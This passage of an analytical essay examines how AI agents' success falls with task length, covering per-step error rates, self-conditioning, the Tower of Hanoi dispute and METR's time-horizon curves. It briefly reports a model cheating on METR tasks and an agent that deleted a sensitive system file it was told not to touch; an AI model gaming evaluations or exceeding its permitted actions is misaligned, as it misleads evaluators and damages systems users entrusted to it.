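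| *GameLogicBench*, Kimi-K3 | 3 | 49% | 36% | 15% |

Every agent had mixed results on a good share of the tasks, so chance clearly matters, but it can't explain the table alone. GPT-6 Astra's average success rate on the 250 security repairs must have been between 60% and 68%. If it had a 64% chance on every task, about 204 tasks would have had mixed results. Only 44 did, so its success depended mostly on which task it was given.

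Agents differ a lot in how often their results change when they repeat a task. *ScienceIDE* (2026), a benchmark built from scientific software, ran each of its 85 hardest tasks at least three times. Within the first three runs, Gemini's result changed on 33 tasks and Astra's on eight.

Individual steps provide more direct evidence. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026) tests agents on emergency procedures in a simulated cockpit, with 12 models attempting 73 tasks three times each. When a model failed a task and had omitted a required step, the researchers checked whether it had performed that step in either of its other two runs. The models had done so for 44.4% to 89.2% of the omitted steps, and ten of the 12 had done so for more than half.

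Those omissions can't come from a missing skill in the simple sense, because the model had performed the same step in another run of the same task. The remaining omissions are harder to interpret, because a model that performs a step half the time would leave it out of both other runs a quarter of the time.

### Why difficulty complicates the test

An agent with no missing skills could still fail some tasks in every run. If it got each step right 99% of the time, it would complete a thousand-step task about once in 23,000 attempts. In a test of eight runs, it would almost certainly fail all eight, and the task would be counted as "never" completed.

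*ORAgentBench* (2026) divides its planning and optimisation problems by difficulty. DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed all three runs on 44% of the easy tasks, 56% of the medium ones and 68% of the hard ones, and passed all three on 22%, 15% and 3%. The share with mixed results varied much less, at 34%, 29% and 29%. Either mechanism could produce this pattern, since harder tasks may need rarer skills or just offer more chances for error.

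*Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) shows how hard it is to establish that an agent can never do a task. A small coding agent failed all eight runs on 83 of 128 tasks. If it could solve a task one time in ten, it would still have a 43% chance of failing all eight runs. When a modified version of the agent tried each of the 83 tasks another eight times, it succeeded in ten of 664 runs and solved seven of the tasks at least once.

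If the agent had a one-in-ten chance on each of the 83 tasks, those runs should have produced about 66 successes. Its chance on most of the tasks was therefore much lower, but not necessarily zero. A 1.5% chance on every task would produce about ten successes across about nine tasks, which is close to the actual result. A somewhat higher chance on a few tasks and no chance on the rest would also produce a similar result. It would take about 200 runs of a single task to tell a 1.5% chance from zero.

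Comparing strong and weak agents doesn't solve the problem. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) ran ten open models three times on each of 396 tasks. For each model, they divided the variance of its results on longer tasks by the variance on shorter ones. The ratio was 2.37 to 2.60 for the four strongest models and 0.26 for the weakest. They call high variance a sign of capability, because weak models fail long tasks uniformly while strong ones sometimes succeed.

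Most of this difference follows from the models' average pass rates. The variance of a pass-or-fail result is p(1 − p), where p is the success rate, so it is small when a model nearly always passes or nearly always fails. DeepSeek V3 passed 93.3% of its runs on shorter tasks and 83.2% on longer ones. Those two rates alone imply a ratio of 2.2, and the measured ratio was 2.49. The weakest model's pass rates imply a ratio of 0.31. The ratios are therefore little help in telling whether weak models lack skills or make many small errors.

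An agent may also fail repeatedly because it misreads an unclear instruction the same way every time, or because the test rejects correct work. Checking whether another agent succeeds helps rule out a broken test. In *CWE-bench*, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 33 of the 68 tasks that GPT-6 Astra never passed, and Astra passed 17 that Opus never passed. Those tasks were possible, and each agent had weaknesses that the other didn't share.

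A better test would divide a long task into pieces and run the agent many times on each piece, starting from a correct state. Suppose an agent has never completed a 500-step task. If its only problem is that it gets each step right 99% of the time, it should pass each of ten 50-step pieces about 60% of the time. If it lacks a skill, it should fail every run of the pieces that need that skill and do much better on the others. This test would miss a skill that matters only over the full length, such as remembering at step 400 a decision made at step 20.

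## Whether the error rate stays constant during a long run

The formula pⁿ assumes that an agent is as reliable at step 400 as at step 1, and that a mistake at one step has no effect on the next. A curve of success against task length is a poor test of these assumptions, because success falls as tasks get longer whether the error rate is constant or rising. A better test is to score every step and calculate the hazard rate, which is the chance of failing at the next step given no failure so far. Researchers have done this mostly with artificial tasks, where a program can compute the right answer at every step.

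### A task with nothing to plan

Sinha and colleagues studied how long a model can keep doing something it already knows how to do. They gave models a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a number from −99 to 99. Each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number, added it to a running total and reported the new total. The prompt supplied the knowledge and the plan, so the model only had to carry out the plan. The researchers tested Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without writing out intermediate steps.

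All but the two smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. With a constant reliability of 99% per turn, that chance would be 86%. A 50% chance implies an average of only about 95.5% per turn, so the model must have become less reliable after the first turn.

The first turn is easier than the rest, because the total starts at zero and the model only has to repeat the number it looks up. But addition wasn't the main difficulty, since models were nearly perfect over long runs when they only had to add two numbers, or only had to look numbers up. Their accuracy declined slowly when they received the numbers directly and kept a running total, and much faster when they also had to look up each number.

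### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Sinha and colleagues also scored each turn separately, counting it as correct if the model added the right number to its own previous total, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy on this measure fell as the run went on. Either the growing text was making the task harder, or the model's earlier mistakes were causing new ones.

To separate the effect of text length from the effect of earlier mistakes, the researchers rewrote the model's past answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. Even when all the past answers were correct, accuracy was lower than at the start, which they attribute to the length of the text. Adding wrong answers lowered it further. They call this further drop self-conditioning, and suggest that it happens because a language model learns to produce likely continuations, and another mistake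 is a likely continuation of a series of mistakes.

With a correct history, larger models stayed much more accurate over a long run, and those with over 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect at turn 100. Model size didn't make a big difference to the effect of wrong answers in the history, which lowered the largest models' accuracy too.

Self-conditioning can't reduce an agent's chance of a flawless run, because it only takes effect after the agent has made a mistake. If the first error ruins the task, only the decline in accuracy that occurs with an error-free history matters, and Qwen3-32B's poor result over 15 turns must have another cause. Self-conditioning does lower partial-credit scores, and it makes recovery harder because an agent that has just made an error is more likely to make another while fixing it.

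In *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) ran a similar experiment on a task that needs no running total. The model rewrites a DNA sequence by replacing each letter with its partner, so an earlier mistake doesn't change the right answer later. Corrupting earlier letters still made the next one more likely to be wrong, and this effect was larger than the benefit of correcting mistakes. Errors anywhere in the answer mattered about twice as much as errors in the last ten letters.

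The study estimated the effect of length statistically rather than varying length directly. About 95% of the decline came within the first 67 letters, and adjusting for past errors shrank the estimated decline by only about a seventh. Length therefore seems to reduce performance considerably early on and very little afterwards. If agents' errors showed this pattern, long runs would still follow the exponential formula, but with a higher error rate than short tests suggest.

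### Which part of the work deteriorates

A single error rate can hide large differences between the parts of a step. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B process a 400-record ledger. For each record, the model had to increase a counter, add two numbers and flag any code that had appeared before.

Over 20 runs totaling 8,000 steps, the counter was never wrong. The error rate for handling the current record stayed between 0.37% and 0.49% per step. The hazard rate for errors in spotting duplicates rose from 0.19% before step 200 to 1.1% after it.

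Much of that rise came from the task getting harder. Codes from 150 or 300 steps earlier could reappear only late in the run, and the model often missed them. It was no worse late in the run than earlier at spotting codes from five or 40 steps back. It also had more old codes to confuse with new ones, and its false alarms rose from one among 3,860 new codes to 39 among 3,740. An agent repairing software faces a similar problem if it has to remember more files and decisions as the job goes on.

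Serval then changed the model's own counter to a number that was ten too high. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number. This differs from self-conditioning because the model made no new mistakes and only carried the inserted error forward. Every later step would be correct under Sinha and colleagues' turn score, but a user who needed the right count would never get it.

### Reasoning models

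Reasoning models, which write out long workings before they answer, did not show self-conditioning in Sinha and colleagues' experiment. With reasoning switched on, the accuracy of Qwen3 models at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. One possible cause is their training, which rewards getting correct results more than producing likely text. Another is that they work out each turn afresh, as their written reasoning didn't refer back to their earlier answers. Asking models without that training to write out their steps did not remove self-conditioning.

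An agent can't always start over after a mistake, because the mistake may have changed its environment. Deleting the wrong file, for example, changes the conditions for every later step, whereas the model's addition errors leave the word list and dictionary intact.

Sinha and colleagues looked for self-conditioning in labelled records of failed agent runs, and estimated that something similar occurred in 20% of failures on GAIA, a test of general assistants, 33% on the simulated shop WebShop and 48% on the household tasks of ALFWorld. This is weaker evidence than the altered histories because they counted cases where an agent kept repeating a mistake, and an agent that lacks a necessary skill will do that too.

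"The Illusion of Diminishing Returns" reports how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. In 2025, GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 managed no more than six. If errors were constant, GPT-5's result would imply an error rate of about 0.01% per addition and Claude's about 0.05%. These are rates of uncorrected errors, since the models could check their work before answering.

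The models in that test are now old, but newer ones still do worse on longer tasks. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests whether models can write code that builds working 3D scenes in which one event has to cause the next. On one set of tasks, GPT-6 Astra's score with 13 stages was about a fifth of its score on short sequences. Its score stayed comparatively stable in the Codex harness, so the decline doesn't depend on the model alone.

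### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

The same distinction between planning and carrying out a plan is central to a dispute that began in June 2025. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper from Apple, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models puzzles of increasing size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 solved small versions but almost never solved large ones. As the puzzles approached the size at which accuracy collapsed, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models lack general problem-solving ability.

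A constant error rate per move could produce much of the collapse in accuracy on larger Tower of Hanoi puzzles. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, from 31 with five disks to 255 with eight and 1,023 with ten. If each move has a 99.5% chance of being correct, the chance of a perfect solution falls from 86% with five disks to 28% with eight and 0.6% with ten. Sinha and colleagues favour this explanation, noting that the models follow the correct plan for many moves before they make a mistake.

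Shojaee and colleagues also put the solution method in the prompt, and the models failed at about the same problem size as before. They treat this as further evidence of weak reasoning, because following a method should be easier than finding one. But if the models already knew the method and were making mistakes while applying it, supplying it wouldn't help.

The positions of the first errors are harder to explain with a constant error rate, because the number of disks shouldn't then affect how soon the first error comes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with 10 disks but made an error before move 50 with 12. The error rate was apparently higher on the larger puzzle from early on, perhaps because the model had more disks to keep track of.

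*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply written mostly by the AI model Claude Opus, argues that the tests confused reasoning with the ability to produce a very long answer. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested this by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. The model still failed consistently when the puzzle had about eight disks or more. They infer that the puzzle's structure makes it difficult.

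Their experiment is evidence that output length isn't the whole explanation, but it doesn't rule out accumulated slips, because dividing 255 moves into short requests still leaves 255 chances to make a mistake. Measuring how often each request succeeds from a correct position would be more informative. When they had two copies of the model take turns, the pair did even worse. It mostly made legal moves but went back and forth without getting closer to the solution, which looks more like a failure of planning than a series of slips.

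In River Crossing, another of the puzzles, people cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be left together. Shojaee and colleagues included unsolvable versions, with six or more pairs of people and a boat for three. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable versions, Gemini reliably solved one with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which takes up to 200 moves. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three.

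But some of the original failures were on solvable versions of River Crossing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed with three pairs and a boat for two, which takes 11 moves, while it almost always completed the 31 moves of the five-disk Tower of Hanoi. A small, constant error rate can explain a failure after hundreds of moves, but this one needs a different explanation, such as a missing skill. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seen few examples of River Crossing in training.

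### Longer tasks in four domains

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, studied agents on more realistic work. Their benchmark, HORIZON, lengthens tasks in web browsing, operating systems, databases and simulated robotics by adding steps such as permission checks or by joining several tasks. They collected over 3,100 runs from agents based on GPT-5 variants and Claude 4 models.

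In each domain, success held fairly steady or declined gradually over the first extensions and then dropped sharply. The drop came after very few extensions on the web tasks and after more on the operating-system and database tasks. With a constant error rate, the largest losses in percentage points would come first, because under pⁿ each added step removes the same fraction of the remaining success. The late drop means that the error rate was rising, that the added steps were harder than the original ones, or that later extensions added more steps than earlier ones.

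Wang and colleagues used an AI judge to sort the failures into seven types. They consider three typical of long tasks: forgetting an instruction that is still in the text, building on an earlier mistake, and losing information that no longer fits in the model's memory. In one example, an agent told not to modify sensitive system files later ran a script that deleted one.

They conclude that planning and memory failures become the most common kinds as tasks get longer. If so, the error rate should rise during a run, since an agent has more to forget at step 200 than at step 20. But their chart of failure types compares the four domains, not short and long tasks, so it doesn't show this shift. The failure labels are also somewhat uncertain. On a sample of 40 failures, agreement was 0.84 between the AI judge and one human expert but 0.61 between two human experts, where 1 is perfect agreement.

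### A sharp drop as tasks get harder

Song and Cai (2026) report a sharper version of the same pattern in *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*. They compare an agent's failure to water boiling, where a small change near a critical point has a large effect. In their main environment, an agent moves objects between rooms and containers, and they vary how many rooms, containers and objects it has to track. Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded every time with five, less often with ten and never with 20 or more. A finer scan put the critical point at about 14.

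Success fell much more sharply than it would have if each thing to track added the same independent risk. All 100 runs succeeded with five things to track and all 100 failed with 20, which implies that −ln(success) rose at least a hundredfold. With equal, independent risks, it would have risen only fourfold, in proportion to the number of things to track.

Song and Cai also found that in more than 70% of the failed runs they could compare, the agent's written record of the situation had become badly inaccurate before the agent attempted an impossible action, typically two steps earlier. This order is more consistent with the agent losing track of a growing situation than with isolated slips.

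The drop may be smaller in other environments. Song and Cai chose their main environment partly because a pilot test had shown large drops there. They also stopped every run at 40 steps, which would have caused some failures if the larger puzzles needed more.

More importantly, Song and Cai held the model fixed and made the task harder, so the drop isn't in itself a competence threshold. It would imply one if more capable models had higher critical points, but the estimates don't fit well with the paper's claim that stronger models collapse later: about 19 for GPT-4o-mini, 16 for the larger GPT-4o, 14 for the newer Claude Haiku 4.5 and 10 for Llama-3 70B. On a puzzle with 15 things to track, the two OpenAI models would usually succeed and the other two would usually fail. That is a threshold in the ability to track this kind of puzzle, and general ability seems to be a poor guide to which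 models have passed it.

### When only some steps are decisive

The corrections so far have made long tasks harder than pⁿ predicts. Arbuzov and colleagues argue for a correction in the other direction. They say that only a few key tokens carry a serious risk of error, and that the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the length of the text. They describe three patterns of growth. To see how much the pattern matters, suppose the first 100 tokens include ten key ones, each with a 5% chance of being wrong, and every other token is always right. The chance that all 100 are correct is then 59.9%.

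| Growth in key tokens | Key tokens in 10,000 | Success over 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to length | 1,000 | practically zero |
| With the square root of length | 100 | 0.6% |
| With the logarithm of length | 20 | 35.8% |
| None after the first 100 | 10 | 59.9% |

The table assumes that ordinary tokens never fail. If each had a constant error rate of 0.001%, they alone would reduce success to about 37% over 100,000 tokens. Success can level off only if their error rate also keeps falling as the text gets longer, as Arbuzov and colleagues believe it does.

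These patterns are still hypotheses. Some of the evidence for them comes from methods that compress a model's input by 99% with little loss of accuracy. This shows that a model can often answer from a small part of what it reads, but not that few of the tokens it writes are decisive.

Whether the error rate stays constant probably depends on the task. An essay may depend on a few early choices, after which most sentences follow easily. An agent that pays 1,000 suppliers needs 1,000 correct account numbers, so the number of decisive steps grows in proportion to the number of payments. In the running-sum task, nearly every step is decisive.

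### How changing error rates move the threshold

Suppose an evaluator tests an agent on 25-step tasks and wants to know how it will do on 100-step tasks. The table compares a constant error rate with one that rises in proportion to the step number and one that falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the step number. The falling rate has the same effect as having the number of key steps grow with the square root of the task length.

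| Error rate during the run | Success on 100 steps, given 84% on 25 | Success on 25 steps needed for 50% on 100 | 50% horizon ÷ 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises with the step number | 6% | 96% | 1.8 |
| Stays constant | 50% | 84% | 3.1 |
| Falls with its square root | 71% | 71% | 9.6 |

An evaluator who assumes a constant error rate will expect an agent to complete half of its 100-step tasks once it completes 84% of its short ones. If the rate rises during a run, the agent must complete 96% of the short tasks first, so it will reach the threshold later than expected. If the rate falls, the agent will reach it earlier. The last column gives a way to tell these cases apart using only the ratio from the horizon formula.

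A changing error rate doesn't necessarily make the threshold sharper. If every model's error rate triples steadily over a run, the average number of errors is twice what it would be if the rate stayed at its starting value. To reach the same success rate, a model then needs half the starting error rate. If α is 1, that takes twice the scale, but going from 10% to 90% success still takes a 22-fold increase in scale.

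The climb becomes narrower if larger models also deteriorate more slowly. For example, doubling the scale might halve the initial error rate and double the number of steps the rate takes to grow by any given factor. On tasks long enough for this growth to dominate, each doubling of scale would then cut −ln(success) to a quarter instead of a half, and the climb would take only about a 4.7-fold increase in scale. Sinha and colleagues' experiment with corrected histories suggests that larger models do deteriorate more slowly, since the largest lost almost no accuracy by turn 100 while smaller ones lost more, but it doesn't show how quickly the deterioration shrinks with scale.

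## How agents' success falls with task length

Researchers can count the steps in a running sum or a disk puzzle, but nobody can say in advance how many steps debugging a large program will take. METR therefore measures a task's length by how long a skilled human takes to do it. On this scale, the hazard rate is per human-minute instead of per step. Human time also reflects difficulty, because a task can take people all day if it has many steps or if a few are hard.

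### How METR calculates a horizon

METR introduced the 50% horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR measures a task's length by paying professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do the task as quickly as they can, then taking the geometric mean of the successful times. Agents then attempt the same tasks, typically six to eight times each, and METR scores every run as a pass or a fail.

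It then fits a curve to each agent's results. The formula in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) is equivalent to

success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the agent's 50% horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time), and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is a quarter of the 50% horizon if β is 1 and shorter still if β is lower. Statisticians call this curve log-logistic.

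On tasks they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, so a ten-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent can work for ten hours.

### The latest horizons

The best agents can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, as Faisal reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), and that length is doubling every 3.6 months. The figures come from METR's 20 November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. The seven-month doubling time in earlier sections was METR's March 2025 estimate, based on models going back to 2019.

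Progress in 2026 was fast even to people who follow the trend closely. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the best 50% horizon at the end of the year, and an 80th percentile of about 40 hours, or one working week. By March, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), her forecasts for software already felt much too conservative.

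METR's older set of 228 tasks provides more detail about individual models. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reproduces the horizons from METR's data file, and the last column here shows the ratio of the two horizons.

| Model | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon | 50% ÷ 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes | 5.4 |
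| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes | 6.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours | 5.6 |

The intervals are wide because the older set has few long tasks. Only five of its 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set. The human times are also rough. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, note that METR couldn't get enough valid human times for 29% of the tasks, so it based their lengths on an expert's guess. METR estimates that four in five of these guesses are within a factor of four of the true length.

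Cheating makes the longest horizons even harder to measure. METR calculated that GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and said neither number was robust.

The growth rate of time horizons is much more certain than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis, including the uncertainty in human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR may also have given its harder tasks to stronger people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and could change the doubling time. This possible bias remains untested.

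The horizons apply mainly to self-contained software tasks that a program can grade. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which an agent operates a computer by looking at the screen. Its November update included tasks that require judgement, such as designing new evaluations of AI models. METR's staff didn't consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

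### Ord's half-life

In *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler curve than METR's. He suggested that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured by the time a human would take, just as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in each minute. The 50% horizon is then a half-life, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing a one-hour task would have a 25% chance of finishing a two-hour task.

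This is the formula pⁿ with human minutes in place of steps, so it gives the same ratios between horizons. The 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model METR had tested at the time, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The second is about a quarter of the first, which is within the margin of error of the ratio Ord's curve predicts. Ord judged by eye that his curve fit the agents' results about as well as METR's did, with one adjustable number instead of two. He offered it as a baseline and asked for a formal comparison.

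People's success rates fell more slowly with task length than a constant hazard rate would predict. In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks. With a constant hazard rate, 12 hours would be eight half-lives, and the success rate would be 0.4%. (Ord's essay gives 6.25%, which comes from halving the rate each time the length doubles instead of every 1.5 hours.) Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the curve might combine people of different abilities.

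### A hazard rate that falls

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which engineers and doctors use to study how the risk of failure or death changes over time:

success = exp(−(t/λ)^k)

The scale λ stretches the whole curve, so doubling it doubles every horizon. The shape k determines how the hazard rate changes as the task goes on. The rate rises if k is above 1, falls if k is below 1, and stays constant if k is 1, which gives Ord's curve. With a k of 0.6, the hazard rate ten hours into a task is about 60% lower than it is one hour in.

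Every agent had a k below 1. The leading agents had values between about 0.6 and 0.9, while humans had a value of about 0.37. Newer agents had a larger λ but about the same k.

This changed Ord's mind, and in February 2026 he wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate. He was persuaded because k was significantly below 1 for every model. The better fit alone wasn't enough, since a curve with an extra adjustable number will always fit at least as well.

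The horizons in the table above also suggest that the hazard rate isn't constant. If it were, the 50% horizon would be 3.1 times the 80% horizon, but for these six models the ratio ranges from 4.3 to 10.3. A Weibull curve with a k of 0.6 gives a ratio of 6.6.

That evidence is weaker than it looks, because METR reads both horizons from one curve, and a few failures on very easy tasks can flatten the whole curve. METR showed this by changing Claude Opus 4.6's results to count every task shorter than 15 minutes as passed. The altered results were strictly better than the real ones, yet the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours.

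Errors in the human times also flatten the curve, since some tasks labelled as two hours long are really much shorter or longer. Using a Weibull curve, METR estimated that without this noise Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon would be 6 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon 1 hour 14 minutes. This lowers the ratio between them from about 10 to 5.5, which corresponds to a k of 0.66. The correction, which METR stresses is very uncertain, suggests that noise accounts for only part of the departure from a constant hazard rate.

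Hamilton's Weibull curve and METR's log-logistic curve fit about equally well, though Ord reports a slight advantage for the log-logistic. METR ran its own test by fitting each curve without one family of related tasks, then predicting the results on that family. The Weibull and most versions of the log-logistic did about equally well, and the best was a log-logistic with the same β for every model.

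### What the choice of curve does to reliability

Curves with the same 50% horizon can differ greatly for short and long tasks. The table assumes an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours, and its other values come from the Weibull formula.

| | k = 1 (constant hazard) | k = 0.6 (many agents) | k = 0.37 (humans) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon | 3.2 hours | 1.5 hours | 28 minutes |
| 99% horizon | 9 minutes | 31 seconds | 0.4 seconds |
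| Success on one-hour tasks | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Success on 100-hour tasks | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

A lower k is therefore better for very long tasks and worse for short ones. If k is 0.6 and an agent completes half of its ten-hour tasks, someone who needs 99% reliability can give it only tasks no longer than about half a minute.

I wouldn't take the 31 seconds literally. The same formula implies, implausibly, that a person with a ten-hour horizon reaches 99% reliability only on tasks shorter than half a second. A log-logistic curve with the same 50% and 80% horizons as the middle column gives a 99% horizon of 69 seconds. In Ord's comparison of the fitted curves, the gap was about 20-fold. He slightly favours the Weibull curve because he finds it more plausible in advance, but concludes that nobody knows the 99% horizon.

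METR declines to publish a 99% time horizon. One of its researchers estimates that measuring it would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them broken or mislabelled. If 2% were broken, even a perfect agent would score 98%, and its 99% horizon would appear to be zero.

### Easy and hard tasks of the same length

METR records whether an agent passed a whole task, not when it went wrong, so its data can't show that hazard rates decline "as a task goes on", as Ord's title describes. A k below 1 means only that agents do better on long tasks than their results on short tasks would predict. Agents might become more reliable as they work, but a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same curve.

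Suppose half of all tasks are easy for an agent, with a half-life of 16 human-hours, and the other half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. The hazard rate is constant within each group. On one-hour tasks, the agent succeeds at 96% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones, for an average of 73%. If all tasks had the same constant hazard rate, this average would imply 8% success on eight-hour tasks. The actual figure is 36%, because the agent still completes 71% of the easy tasks. As tasks get longer, the agent fails nearly all the hard ones, so the decline in its overall success rate slows to that of the easy ones, even though the agent doesn't get better during a task.

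Ord noted in 2025 that if people have different constant hazard rates, their combined success rate would decline more slowly than an exponential curve. The same applies to a mixture of tasks with different hazard rates.

METR's tasks vary a great deal in difficulty, even when they are similar in length. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, estimates that a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard for an agent as a typical task 4.7 times longer.

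A rough calculation shows that this much variation could be enough on its own. If each task had a constant hazard rate, but the rates varied across tasks by a factor of 4.7 per standard deviation, the 50% horizon would be about 5.5 times the 80% horizon. A Weibull curve has that ratio when k is about 0.66, close to what Hamilton found. Alex Barry, a statistician who works with METR, thinks the 4.7 is too high because it includes errors in the guessed human times. Those errors also lower the fitted k, so they would affect both the calculated k and the fitted one.

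Repeated runs provide more direct evidence of mixing. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, which is close to GPT-5's 50% horizon, GPT-5 always passed about a third, always failed about a third, and passed the rest only some of the time. If it had had a 50% chance of passing each task on every run, six runs would have produced both passes and failures on 97% of the tasks.

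The mixture of constant hazard rates can't fully explain this either, since it would still give mixed results on about 60% of tasks. GPT-5's success depended even more on which task it was doing, as it would if the model lacked the skills some tasks require.

Agents show little sign of actually becoming more reliable as they work. In the experiments that scored each step, error rates mostly rose during a run or levelled off after an early increase. So I think a k below 1 more likely comes from varying difficulty and noise in the human times. An evaluator could check this by recording when each agent first goes wrong on a task and comparing the hazard rate early and late in that task.

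### How long the climb takes

Under the Weibull formula, raising an agent's success rate on a task of fixed length from 10% to 90% requires (t/λ)^k to fall 21.9-fold, so λ has to grow by a factor of 21.9^(1/k). That is about 22-fold if k is 1, the case of constant step errors, and 170-fold if k is 0.6.

These are 4.5 doublings if k is 1 and 7.4 if k is 0.6. At METR's latest rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, the climb takes 1.3 years if k is 1 and 2.2 years if k is 0.6. The table also shows the times for the stretches before and after the climb. All of these times are calculated, not measured.

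| Rise in success | Growth in λ if k = 1 | Time | Growth in λ if k = 0.6 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 10% | 3-fold | 6 months | 6-fold | 10 months |
| 10% to 90% | 22-fold | 16 months | 170-fold | 27 months |
| 90% to 99% | 10-fold | 12 months | 50-fold | 20 months |

The conversion assumes that λ grows as fast as the 50% horizon and that k stays the same. Hamilton's fits support this, as does METR's finding that using a single slope for all models gives the best predictions. In the original 2025 data, the 50% horizon doubled every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 213, as expected if agents were improving by the same factor at every length.

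The horizon must grow even more if success follows METR's own curve, which is log-logistic. If that curve has the same 50% and 80% horizons as the Weibull curve with a k of 0.6, the horizon must grow about 400-fold, which takes 2.6 years.

These estimates all describe a gradual climb rather than a sharp threshold, at least for the average over software tasks of a given length. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5. At that pace, a developer would release about six models during the 16-month climb and ten or eleven during the 27-month one, so evaluators would see many intermediate success rates. The climb is still quick by the standards of most institutions. A company that sees an agent fail nine times in ten and waits two years before testing again could find that newer agents usually succeed.

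Tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes may be an exception. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each of METR's tasks is for AI models, and found that difficulty hardly increases across this range. A small gain in ability could therefore raise a model's horizon from three minutes to 30, while the next tenfold increase, to five hours, takes a much larger gain. Nguyen and Fithian's curve, which allows for this flat stretch, predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's did. An agent passing through this range would seem to improve suddenly, mainly because human time is a poor measure of difficulty there.

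Individual tasks can also have sharper thresholds than the average shows. If varying difficulty lowers k, the 27-month climb is an average of shorter climbs that start at different times. With a constant hazard rate, the success rate on any particular task would take 16 months to rise from 10% to 90%. On a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length, the climb would start about eight months later, the time the horizon takes to grow 4.7-fold. If agents fail a task because they lack a skill, the climb could take much less than 16 months, and its timing would depend on when developers train a model that has the skill.

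## How recovery and voting change the arithmetic

The formula pⁿ gives the chance of finishing a task if any single error ruins it. But an agent can repair some of its errors, and a developer can run each step several times and keep the most common answer. Recovery and voting allow an agent to finish long tasks with much lower step reliability than the formula would require. They can also make the rise from failure to success steeper.

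### When an agent repairs some of its errors

Suppose an agent makes an error on a share ε of its steps and repairs a share r of those errors in time to save the task. Each step then ruins the task with probability ε(1 − r), so

success = (1 − ε(1 − r))ⁿ

The table uses an error rate of 5% per step.

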